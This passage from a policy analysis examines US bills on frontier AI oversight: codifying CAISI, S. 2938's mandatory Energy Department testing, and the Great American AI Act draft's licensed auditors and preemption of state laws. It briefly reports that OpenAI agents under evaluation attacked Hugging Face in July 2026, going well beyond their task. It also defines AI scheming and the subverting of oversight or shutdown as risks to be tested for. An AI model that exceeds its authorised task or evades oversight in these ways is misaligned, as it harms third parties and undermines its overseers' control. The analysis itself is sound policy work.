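There is a reasonable case for waiting to put the center into law. It has outlasted the order that preceded it, a change of party in the White House and the loss of several directors. It has produced detailed evaluations, kept its access to American models and received an appropriation. Its six tasks have barely changed since June 2025. An informal office can also adapt quickly, while a bad statute could lock in an outdated list of duties or, like H.R. 9363, restrict how regulators use what the center learns.

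The center survived because everyone with the power to close it chose not to. The same people could remove its director within days, change its public purpose, or move its most important work elsewhere. Developers and prospective employees have to plan around that uncertainty. A researcher considering a job there in 2026 could not know who would run the center, how much it would publish, or whether its evaluations would still matter a year later.

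The bills to codify the center would fix only some of these problems. H.R. 9363 sets a deadline for appointing a director, but that would not keep the director in the post. The bill would require the center to evaluate frontier models, but the president could still give the NSA the leading role in a parallel program. It also lets the center decide whether to publish its evaluations.

The administration has been willing to keep the center open without a law, so the changes since 2025 make a stronger case for a law that secures its testing duties, publication and funding than for one that only keeps it open.

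## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: mandatory testing at the Department of Energy

Codifying CAISI would still let each developer decide whether the government may test an unreleased model. On September 29, 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would take this decision away from the largest developers by requiring them to participate in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy. It doesn't mention NIST or CAISI, so the center could continue its voluntary work.

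The program's stated purpose is to give Congress test data on which to base later regulation. Hawley said testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks" (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

### Roots in the 2023 framework

The two senators had asked for stronger regulation in September 2023, when they led a Judiciary subcommittee on technology. Their framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would have had to register information about its models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.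 The body could have audited applicants, and victims could have sued the companies.

Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). S. 2938 came two years later and omitted the licenses, audits and required risk-management programs. Dropping the risk-management condition matters most for safety frameworks, because a licensing body would have had to examine a company's risk management before licensing it.

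An earlier bill from 2024, now defunct, would also have had the Department of Energy evaluate AI risks. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* contains its text.

### Who would have to take part

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order and Romney's bill. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law, which, as with a bill, requires a majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

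A "covered" developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A start-up that heavily retrained a very large open model would probably count, as would a company that had only taken steps to begin a training run. The latter suggests that a developer's duties could start well before release.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supported the bill but objected that it does not require disclosure before developers train models or use them internally. The bill indeed has no clause requiring developers to announce a training run. But their duty to supply information does not depend on deployment, so the Secretary of Energy could probably ask about a model still in training if the department knew it existed. A developer might argue that the bill defines an advanced system as one that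 "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a half-finished model has not reached that number.

### What the Energy Secretary could demand

Covered developers would have two duties: to participate in the program, and to give the Secretary, on request, whatever is necessary to carry it out. The bill says this may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
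- its "interface engine or other implementation," which probably means the software through which people use it;
- details of its training, architecture or "other aspects."

Access to the weights would give the department a much stronger testing power than anything in the earlier bills. With the weights and the code, the department could run a model on its own computers, as CAISI does with Chinese open-weight models. The office proposed in Romney's bill would have had to argue that its right to "additional materials" covered the model itself.

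The duty to participate is less clear, because the bill never defines participation. The program must "offer" testing, a word that better fits a voluntary service. A developer could argue that it had participated by answering the department's requests and was free to decline the test. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the heading of section 4, "Obligation to participate," and might not help the developer much, since the department could demand the weights and test the model anyway.

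### The ban and the fine

Nobody may deploy a covered system without fulfilling both duties. As in Romney's bill, deployment means giving outsiders access, which includes releasing a model as open source but not using it inside the company. A developer that ignored a request for information about an internal model could still be fined.

The minimum fine is $1 million for each day of a violation, which was the maximum in Romney's bill.

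How much that sum matters depends on the company's revenue. The Great American AI Act draft classes a business as a "large frontier developer" if its revenue exceeds $500 million, according to a summary from Representative Obernolte's office. A company just above that threshold would lose about 73 percent of a year's revenue. The leading developers earn far more, and for a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the minimum fine would be about 1.8 percent, slightly less than a week's revenue.

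Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the fine as large enough to stop even the biggest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. At the minimum rate, that seems doubtful for a company whose new model brings in tens of millions of dollars a day, but the bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose much more. The start-up with its retrained open model would face the same daily minimum as OpenAI. The bill does not name an official to seek the fine, and unlike Romney's bill, it provides for no prison sentences.

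### What the program would test

The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. The bill sets no separate start date for developers' duties or the deployment ban, so read literally, it might require developers to join the program before it exists. A court would probably treat the duties as beginning when the program opened.

The program would run standardized and classified tests. Its red teams would have to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and its methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks the department expected in the real world. Where feasible, the program would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" evaluations, in which the testers presumably would not know whose model they were testing.

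The tests are meant to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The bill uses this term for a loss-of-control scenario, scheming behavior, a risk that an adversary will turn the system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets," or an attempt at any of these.

A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

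- acts contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

"Scheming behavior" means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. With access to the weights, testers could look for hidden capabilities by retraining a model to bring out abilities that it did not show in ordinary tests.

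These definitions fill a large gap in Romney's bill, which was about people misusing AI. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have qualified as a loss-of-control scenario, since OpenAI's agents went well beyond the evaluation they were supposed to be doing. Hawley opened an investigation into the attack, as the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported. His bill probably would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were being tested and a ban on releasing models would not have applied. The Energy Department would have learned of the danger in time only if it had already been examining those models.

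### Reports to developers and Congress

After testing a system, the program would give the participating developer a formal report on the risks it had evaluated and the relevant safety measures. It would also recommend ways to contain or reduce those risks. The department would give Congress its broader conclusions. Blumenthal said in the sponsors' announcement that the program would provide information to the public, but the bill does not require it to publish anything.

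Those conclusions would go into a plan for permanent federal oversight, due within 360 days of enactment. If the department took the full 90 days to open the program, it would have about nine months to test models, analyze the results and write the plan. The plan would have to:

- summarize what the tests found about abilities such as self-replication and automated AI development;
- recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements;
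- outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically;
- suggest whether the work needs more money, a new office or a new agency;
- assess whether the systems could escape human oversight, approach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence.

The bill carries over the licensing idea from 2023, but it would let the Energy Secretary decide whether to recommend a licensing system, and Congress could ignore the recommendation. The Secretary would have to update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

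### Mandatory participation without a pass mark

Much of the coverage described S. 2938 as a government approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* said that a developer could not deploy a model until it met "required safety criteria." Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) said that developers would have to submit information for "testing and approval."

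The bill sets no safety criteria and does not assign anyone to approve models. Developers must take part in the testing and provide what the Secretary of Energy requests. The deployment ban does not apply to developers that do both, whatever the tests find.

If a red team found that a new model could help an attacker shut down part of the power grid, the program would describe the danger in its report to the developer and recommend safeguards. The developer could reject the advice and release the model the next day without breaking this law.

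| What the developer does | May it deploy under S. 2938? | Minimum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a valid request for the weights | No | $1 million a day |
| Cooperates, and the tests find little risk | Yes | None |
| Cooperates, and the tests find a severe risk | Yes | None |
| Cooperates, then breaks its own safety framework | Yes | None |

The department might still be able to delay a release. S. 2938 has no deadline like the 90-day limit in Romney's bill, so a Secretary who disliked the results could keep asking for more material and say that the developer had not finished participating. The developer could answer that the extra material was not "necessary to carry out the program," but few companies would want to test that argument in court while risking penalties of at least $1 million a day. This gives some support to Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Reason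 quoted as calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." But such a veto would depend on a strained reading of the law, and it would fail against a developer that had plainly supplied everything.

Coyle (2025), in *Review*, argued that the duty to provide information and the penalty that enforces it already amount to a "de facto regulatory scheme," and expected the program to grow into active regulation. Unlike the Cantwell and Obernolte bills, this bill has no clause ruling out new enforcement authority. The plan it requires makes that growth quite likely, but any licensing system would still need a new law.

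Hawley has described the bill as less sweeping than some of its critics have. "It's pretty modest, our bill is, honestly," he said in spring 2026, in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. He wanted the government to keep track of national security risks. That is a fair description of the deployment rule, but a less fair one of the power to demand a company's model weights and training data.

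### Could the department examine a safety framework?

S. 2938 would give the Energy Department broad power to require testing, which CAISI lacks. The department's power to judge compliance would be much narrower. It would cover only whether a developer had participated and answered the Secretary's requests, because the bill sets no safety rule that a model must meet.

The power to review safety plans is less clear, because the bill never mentions safety frameworks. The Secretary could read any framework that a company had published, and could arguably demand unpublished parts, such as the detailed criteria for a "high" risk rating. The bill's list of materials is open-ended, and the program must report on "safety measures" and recommend ways to reduce risks, which would be hard to do well without knowing which precautions the developer already planned.

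A developer could object that a framework describes how a company makes decisions, while the bill calls for information about an AI system. This objection seems strongest for documents that do not concern a particular model, such as safety committee minutes, and weak for the part of a framework that specifies which safeguards a model must have before release.

Even if the Secretary obtained the whole framework, the bill would not require anyone to assess its quality, and a developer without a framework would not have to write one. If OpenAI rated a model "medium" and the department's tests indicated "high," the department could tell OpenAI and Congress, but it could not correct the rating or make OpenAI follow its own rule against deployment.

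Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to go further by requiring developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update. He was not endorsing S. 2938, and such a law could require safety plans without giving the government a copy of the model weights.

### Objections to the bill

The demand for weights creates a security problem, because each extra copy is another target for thieves. The bill has no rules for how the department must store the weights, who may see them or when it must delete them. Coyle also objected that nothing would stop the department from sharing a developer's information or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. Existing law protects trade secrets and classified material from public-records requests, so that part of the objection is somewhat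 overstated. But the Cantwell bill and Obernolte's 2026 bill explicitly protect developers' material, and S. 2938 could easily have done the same.

MIRI saw the near-total disclosure as one of the bill's main strengths, because it would show the government what the most advanced systems can do and how developers made them. The bill permits the Secretary to demand a model's weights but does not require it. Testing a model on the developer's own computers would avoid creating another copy of the weights, but the developer would then control the test conditions.

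The bill defines incidents broadly. Its definition of loss of control covers both an agent that deletes its operator's safety controls and a chatbot that writes 200 words when a user asks for 100, because both act contrary to their instructions. The practical harm is limited because an incident does not trigger a fine or a ban, but counting trivial errors could make the program's statistics nearly useless for measuring danger. The labor-market category is also difficult to evaluate, because a laboratory test may show that a model can do an accountant's work but not how many accountants will lose their jobs. According to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), Hawley included the category out of concern for workers and property rights.

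The bill's wording may be too narrow in places. The weaponization category applies to foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organizations and other adversaries "of the United States Government." A lone criminal trying to poison a town's water might fall outside it, although the infrastructure category would probably cover that case.

The threshold of 10^26 operations would become outdated as training grew more efficient, as would the one in Romney's bill. Biometric Update saw the provision for a new definition as a solution, but changing the definition would be slow because it requires a joint resolution. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which analyzed the 2023 framework, pointed to "effective compute," a measure Anthropic uses to account for more efficient training. It also recommended a fast exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic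 risk, but S. 2938 includes neither the measure nor the exemption.

The bill's most contentious phrase is "potential nationalization." If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, and the bill mentions a government takeover of AI developers as one option. Superintelligence here means AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. Reason called the provision ominous. MIRI replied that it showed the sponsors were taking superintelligence seriously, and Biometric Update reported that Hawley and Blumenthal considered planning for extreme scenarios a strength. The provision would let the department propose nationalization but not carry it out. Critics can reasonably worry that an official study would make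 nationalization easier to defend, but Congress could also use the study's evidence to reject the idea.

Testing before release also misses problems that appear only when many people use a model. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, wanted governments to combine this testing with reporting of harmful incidents. The 2023 framework included such reporting. S. 2938 would let the department request information about a deployed model, but it would not require developers to report problems without being asked.

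The bill authorizes no money for this work. The Energy Department could probably use some of its existing staff and supercomputers, but without an appropriation it would have to take them away from other work.

Some of the bill's early supporters have since asked for more than it provides. In 2025, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, his organization and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, said a federal law should at minimum include binding government safety standards and independent audits of models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). S. 2938 would require cooperation with testing, but it would not meet the demand for binding standards.

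### The response in Washington

The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, but neither Cruz nor the administration was receptive to new rules. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* noted that the White House was warning at the time that regulation could slow innovation and weaken the US in its competition with China. Executive Order 14409 later showed that the administration preferred a voluntary review before release, led by other agencies. In August 2026, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

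LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill tracker entry from June 2026, still lists the bill's last action as its referral to committee nine months earlier. The bill appears to have no House companion, and LegiPlex, another tracker, lists none.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried to revive the bill after the Hugging Face attack. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they asked congressional leaders in September for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX." Two weeks later, Trump called the companies' new voluntary safety commitments "morally binding."

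Cruz, the chairman of the committee that held S. 2938, was negotiating a different AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators were considering making companies responsible for designing safe products, with a role for the federal courts.

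At a hearing on September 30, Hawley promoted another bill he was planning, which would make AI companies liable for recklessly designed agents, while Blumenthal urged senators to support S. 2938. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) found most of the subcommittee's other Republicans closer to Trump's position, particularly on competition with China. One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, the stages that S. 2938 covers least clearly.

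OpenAI told Roll Call that it supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar," but did not say whether S. 2938 would do so. The statement commits the company to very little, since a testing mandate, a liability law or a much weaker disclosure rule could all fit that description.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will expire with this Congress in January unless enacted. The next Senate may be more receptive. In a November letter about the choice of majority leader, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) said that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. A Democratic majority would replace Cruz as chairman of the Commerce Committee, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that passed. Hickenlooper's priorities for the new leader included outside evaluators and clear rules for holding AI companies accountable, but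 he did not mention a testing program at the Energy Department.

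## The Great American AI Act draft: licensed auditors under CAISI

S. 2938 would have the government test models but would not assign anyone to check whether developers follow their safety frameworks. That check is central to the discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would put CAISI into law and have it license private auditors. The largest developers would have to publish frameworks, follow them and open their records to these auditors. In exchange, the draft would bar states from regulating AI development for three years.

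The 269-page text took months to negotiate. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis of the draft, Obernolte had backed the failed 2025 attempt to block state AI laws and then looked for a Democrat willing to support a new attempt. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, joined them in releasing the draft.

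### Which developers and which risks

The draft defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. A "large frontier developer" is one that took in more than $500 million. Both would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell CAISI about serious safety incidents, but only large frontier developers would need a framework and an auditor.

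These revenue tests exempt small companies, but they would also exempt a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and trained a model more capable than any on the market. Such a company could have no duties under the draft until the year after its revenue passed $50 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the California, New York and Illinois laws the draft borrows from have no revenue minimum for their basic duties.

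Frameworks would have to deal with "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of three ways:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
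- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers loss of control, which Romney's bill does not. It is narrower on hacking. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power company, the gang would arguably be supplying human oversight, so the definition might not cover the attack.

### What developers would have to publish

Within a year of the draft becoming law, each large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework for all its frontier models. The framework would explain how the company sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also cover outside assessments, protection of unreleased model weights, responses to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

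The draft does not specify which tests a company must run or how much risk is acceptable. A company could probably cover the whole list in a few pages of generalities. Bullock writes that xAI does something like this under California's law, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary set a "minimum quality" for frameworks and reports, along with rules on thresholds and methods. This power could matter more than the list, but only if the Secretary wants to use it, and Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

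A developer releasing a new or substantially changed model would have to publish a report by the day of release. The report would describe the model's intended uses, the developer's risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The developer could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explained why. It would be illegal to knowingly mislead readers of the report about catastrophic risk.

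Developers would have 15 days to tell CAISI about a "critical safety incident," meaning theft of or tampering with model weights, a failure of safeguards, or loss of control of a model. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours for ordinary incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the draft would cover incidents even if no one was harmed. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. CAISI would also open a confidential channel for reports on the risks of models that developers use internally, though the draft does not clearly require developers to send any.

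### How the auditors would work

The draft calls its auditors independent verification organizations, or IVOs. To get a license, an applicant would send CAISI a plan describing its tests, its methods, and how it would ensure that developers fixed the problems it found. CAISI could approve the plan only if the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. CAISI would also have to find every part of the plan adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models the applicant audits.

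The draft defines that phrase through a cost-benefit test. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and sees a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily, although many people would find that risk unacceptable. Auditors would also have to estimate a product's benefits, which its developer will present favorably, and the probability of disasters that have never happened.

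Each large developer would have to retain a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law and with its own framework, and whether that framework and the developer's other precautions were good enough.

The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, and the auditor would have to report any material limits on its work. Access to systems should be enough for the auditor to test an unreleased model, although the draft does not require the auditor to run its own tests. If the auditor learned between audits that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell CAISI, and the developer would have seven more to respond.

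The audit reports would go to CAISI's director and to any state attorney general who opted in. The reports would be exempt from public-records requests, so the public would see only CAISI's periodic summaries of findings across companies.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Who may audit, and to what minimum standard | CAISI |
| How good a published framework must be | The Commerce Secretary, by regulation |
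| Which tests to promise and where to set danger thresholds | The developer, within those regulations |
| Whether the developer followed its framework | The auditor |
| Whether the framework is adequate | The auditor |
| Whether to order an extra audit | CAISI |
| Whether to sue | The US attorney general or a participating state's |

CAISI would thus gain real power to review safety plans, but would exercise it mostly through licensed auditors. It could demand an auditor's full report and supporting material and order a second audit to check the first, but it could not make a developer hand over a model for CAISI scientists to test. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, supports this arrangement on the grounds that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technologies as the developers they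 check.

The timetable looks tight. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint its director. That would leave about seven months to write the licensing rules, take public comments and approve the first auditors before developers would have to retain one. The draft does not specify what a developer should do if no licensed auditor exists by then.

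### A skipped evaluation

Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to testing whether each new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. On March 1, the company releases a model without running the test while racing a competitor. In June, its auditor looks for the results and finds none.

The company has broken the law, because the draft requires it to comply with its framework. The bills from Cantwell, Obernolte, Romney and Hawley include no such duty. The draft lets a developer make a major change to its framework and publish the change, with a justification, up to 30 days later. If the company had dropped the test from its framework in late February and announced this in late March, it might have broken no rule, although the auditor could still have called the new framework inadequate.

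The auditor would record the failure in its report to CAISI and recommend a remedy, such as running the test at once. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer would have to send CAISI its own report on what it had done or planned to do. The auditor would attach a signed opinion on whether those steps were enough. Two weeks later, the developer would have to tell the auditor what actions, "if any," it had taken.

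CAISI could then order a follow-up audit or refer the matter to the US attorney general. It could not fine the company, order it to run the test or suspend sales of the model. The auditor probably could not go to the attorney general directly, because it can refer only violations of the audit section, and the duty to follow a framework is in the transparency section. However, a participating state attorney general would already have the audit report.

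The US attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. If a company skipped a promised test on March 1 and ran it on July 1, the violation would have lasted 122 days and the maximum penalty would be $122 million, about two days' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The company could argue that it broke its promise only once and owes at most $1 million. The injunction might matter more to the company, since a judge could order the test and perhaps bar the company from offering the model until the test was done.

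The US attorney general could also do nothing, in which case a participating state could sue under the federal law. If the attorney general later sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution. A lenient federal settlement could therefore end the state's case too.

Like Obernolte's other bills, the draft bars regulatory use of information that a company gives CAISI. As a further defense, the company could argue that this protects the report it had to send after the audit. A court would probably disagree, because the draft also directs CAISI to refer matters arising from audits for enforcement.

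Other findings would lead to different results:

| What the auditor finds | Has the developer broken the law? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| It skipped a test that its framework promised | Yes | $1 million a day |
| It denied the auditor necessary records | Yes | $1 million a day |
| It followed a framework that the auditor considers inadequate | Only if the framework violates Commerce regulations | None without such regulations |
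| It rejected the auditor's recommendations | Apparently not | None stated |

The draft is much stricter about broken promises than about weak ones. Bullock considers this a flaw and doubts that CAISI could safely fix it through regulation, because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into a statute. He reports that Trahan's office has signaled it might fix the problem in a later version.

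### When the developer pays the auditor

The draft has each developer retain its own auditor, which presumably means choosing and paying it. Discussing the Illinois law, which requires audits but doesn't license auditors, Bullock warns that audit firms would compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and that standards would fall. Having few clients makes this worse, because an auditor with five of equal size could lose a fifth of its income by offending one.

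Under the draft, CAISI would write conflict-of-interest rules and require auditors to disclose their funding. A senior official at the audit firm would have to certify that each report was accurate and that the firm had no conflicts. CAISI would have to revoke a firm's license if a change compromised its independence, if it departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard for acceptable risk. CAISI could also order a second audit to validate the first, which would make a careless report risky for the firm that wrote it.

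The draft also weakens these incentives by making licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had audited, unless the victims could prove by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The sponsors evidently adapted this provision from a law on medical emergencies, since it still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the injured person. Immunity is useful because few firms would audit frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But Bullock argues that the threat of a lawsuit is the only thing that might discourage companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors under the Illinois system. Because the draft would mostly remove that threat, the main check on auditors would be CAISI's willingness to revoke their licenses.

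Revoking an auditor's license is hard when only a few firms have one, since each revocation could leave developers without an auditor. CAISI could reduce the pressure by assigning auditors to companies or requiring them to rotate. The draft mentions neither, though the broad rulemaking power it grants might allow both.

NetChoice, a tech industry group, told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, though the group otherwise supported the effort (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

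### The center's other work and its money

The draft lists 27 duties for CAISI, including supervising auditors. The center would also evaluate American and foreign AI systems, write voluntary security guidelines, compare progress between countries and advise the president. Several duties match those in Young and Cantwell's 2026 bill. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy. Had this rule been in force, the center would have had a stronger claim to a role in Executive Order 14409.

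The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director without Senate confirmation. The draft sets no fixed term, so it would not prevent turnover like the center had in 2026. It also does not place the center inside NIST, which Bullock reads as a move out of the standards agency. That makes sense for an office that would issue binding rules.

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, the amount Obernolte later sought in his stand-alone CAISI bill. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, up to the cost of the work. Trahan's office compared the $100 million with a current appropriation of $15 million, though Roll Call has reported $10 million for fiscal 2026. The draft would lift NIST's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts and set no such limit for the center.

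J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the rules would mean much without federal staff to enforce them. "It's just words on paper," he said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The money would help if Congress appropriated it, but it would pay for CAISI to supervise auditors, while the Justice Department and the states would bring the lawsuits.

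### Three years without state laws on AI development

Section 121 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, whether or not it is a frontier model. Development includes choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. States could still apply general laws, such as those on civil rights or consumer fraud, and regulate what happens once a model is deployed. People could still sue under state common law.

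According to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" three state laws on frontier safety: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking. Roll Call noted that the text itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. States could not enforce any of these laws in the areas section 121 covers, but they could help enforce the federal replacement for the frontier laws.

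The draft's ban on state laws has no starting date, so it would presumably take effect at once, while the federal framework and audit duties replacing those laws would begin up to a year later. In the meantime, California would have to stop enforcing a framework requirement that already applies. The new transparency and audit duties, the center's legal basis and the ban on state laws would all expire three years after enactment, leaving about two years for audits.

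Most of the legal dispute is about the word "specifically." Bullock found no existing preemption law that uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have little to guide them. He expects them to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state might not be able to ban chatbots with a particular behavior if companies could comply only by retraining them. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas and Colorado law, and might override state laws on child safety in chatbots.

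The draft's definition of development includes most of what a company does to make a model behave safely, which supports Bullock on the main point. The essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, calls the preemption "extremely narrow." The preemption is narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, which would have covered most state rules on AI models and systems.

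### Who opposed the bargain

House Democrats rejected the draft on the day it appeared. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, said in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Lieu later said there were "a lot of issues it does not cover" and promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. The co-chairs are unlikely to have objected to codifying CAISI, since Lieu had his own bill to do that and Foushee cosponsored Obernolte's two weeks later.

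Union leaders Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants called the draft a "giveaway to the AI industry" and gave it a "hard no," the Washington Examiner reported. Although the draft includes provisions for workers, such as a duty to disclose when AI is a substantial factor in mass layoffs, they objected that it would also block state laws and leave a few billionaires free to act as they liked.

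More than 130 signatories, including four large unions and several AI safety groups, made the fullest objection in a letter published as Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. They argued that development and deployment can't be separated in practice, because the way to stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon is to train it not to. Companies could therefore challenge almost any state AI law as a rule on development. Even if the companies lost, the cost of the case might deter a state attorney general with a small budget. The signatories also said the draft would not keep a single dangerous product off the market. That is close to true, since the closest it comes is a court order against a company that has broken its own framework.

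Many safety advocates liked the audits but opposed the preemption of state laws that came with them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought it riskier to do without independent auditors than to rely on them, but he did not think the draft justified preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. His group ran ads against it in Trahan's home state and published a June 16 letter in which state lawmakers wrote that it would "tie the hands of lawmakers" at a time of rapid change (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). A day later, Massachusetts advocacy groups asked Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Some conservatives also objected, including Chip Roy, a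 Texas Republican, who called federal preemption a "non-starter."

### The case for the draft, and what became of it

The sponsors answered that states would still help enforce the law. State attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and bring cases, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure," in the words of Trahan's office. The office also presented the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to return to the subject. This is a fair reply to the fear of a permanent ban, but three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could extend the preemption without strengthening the audits.

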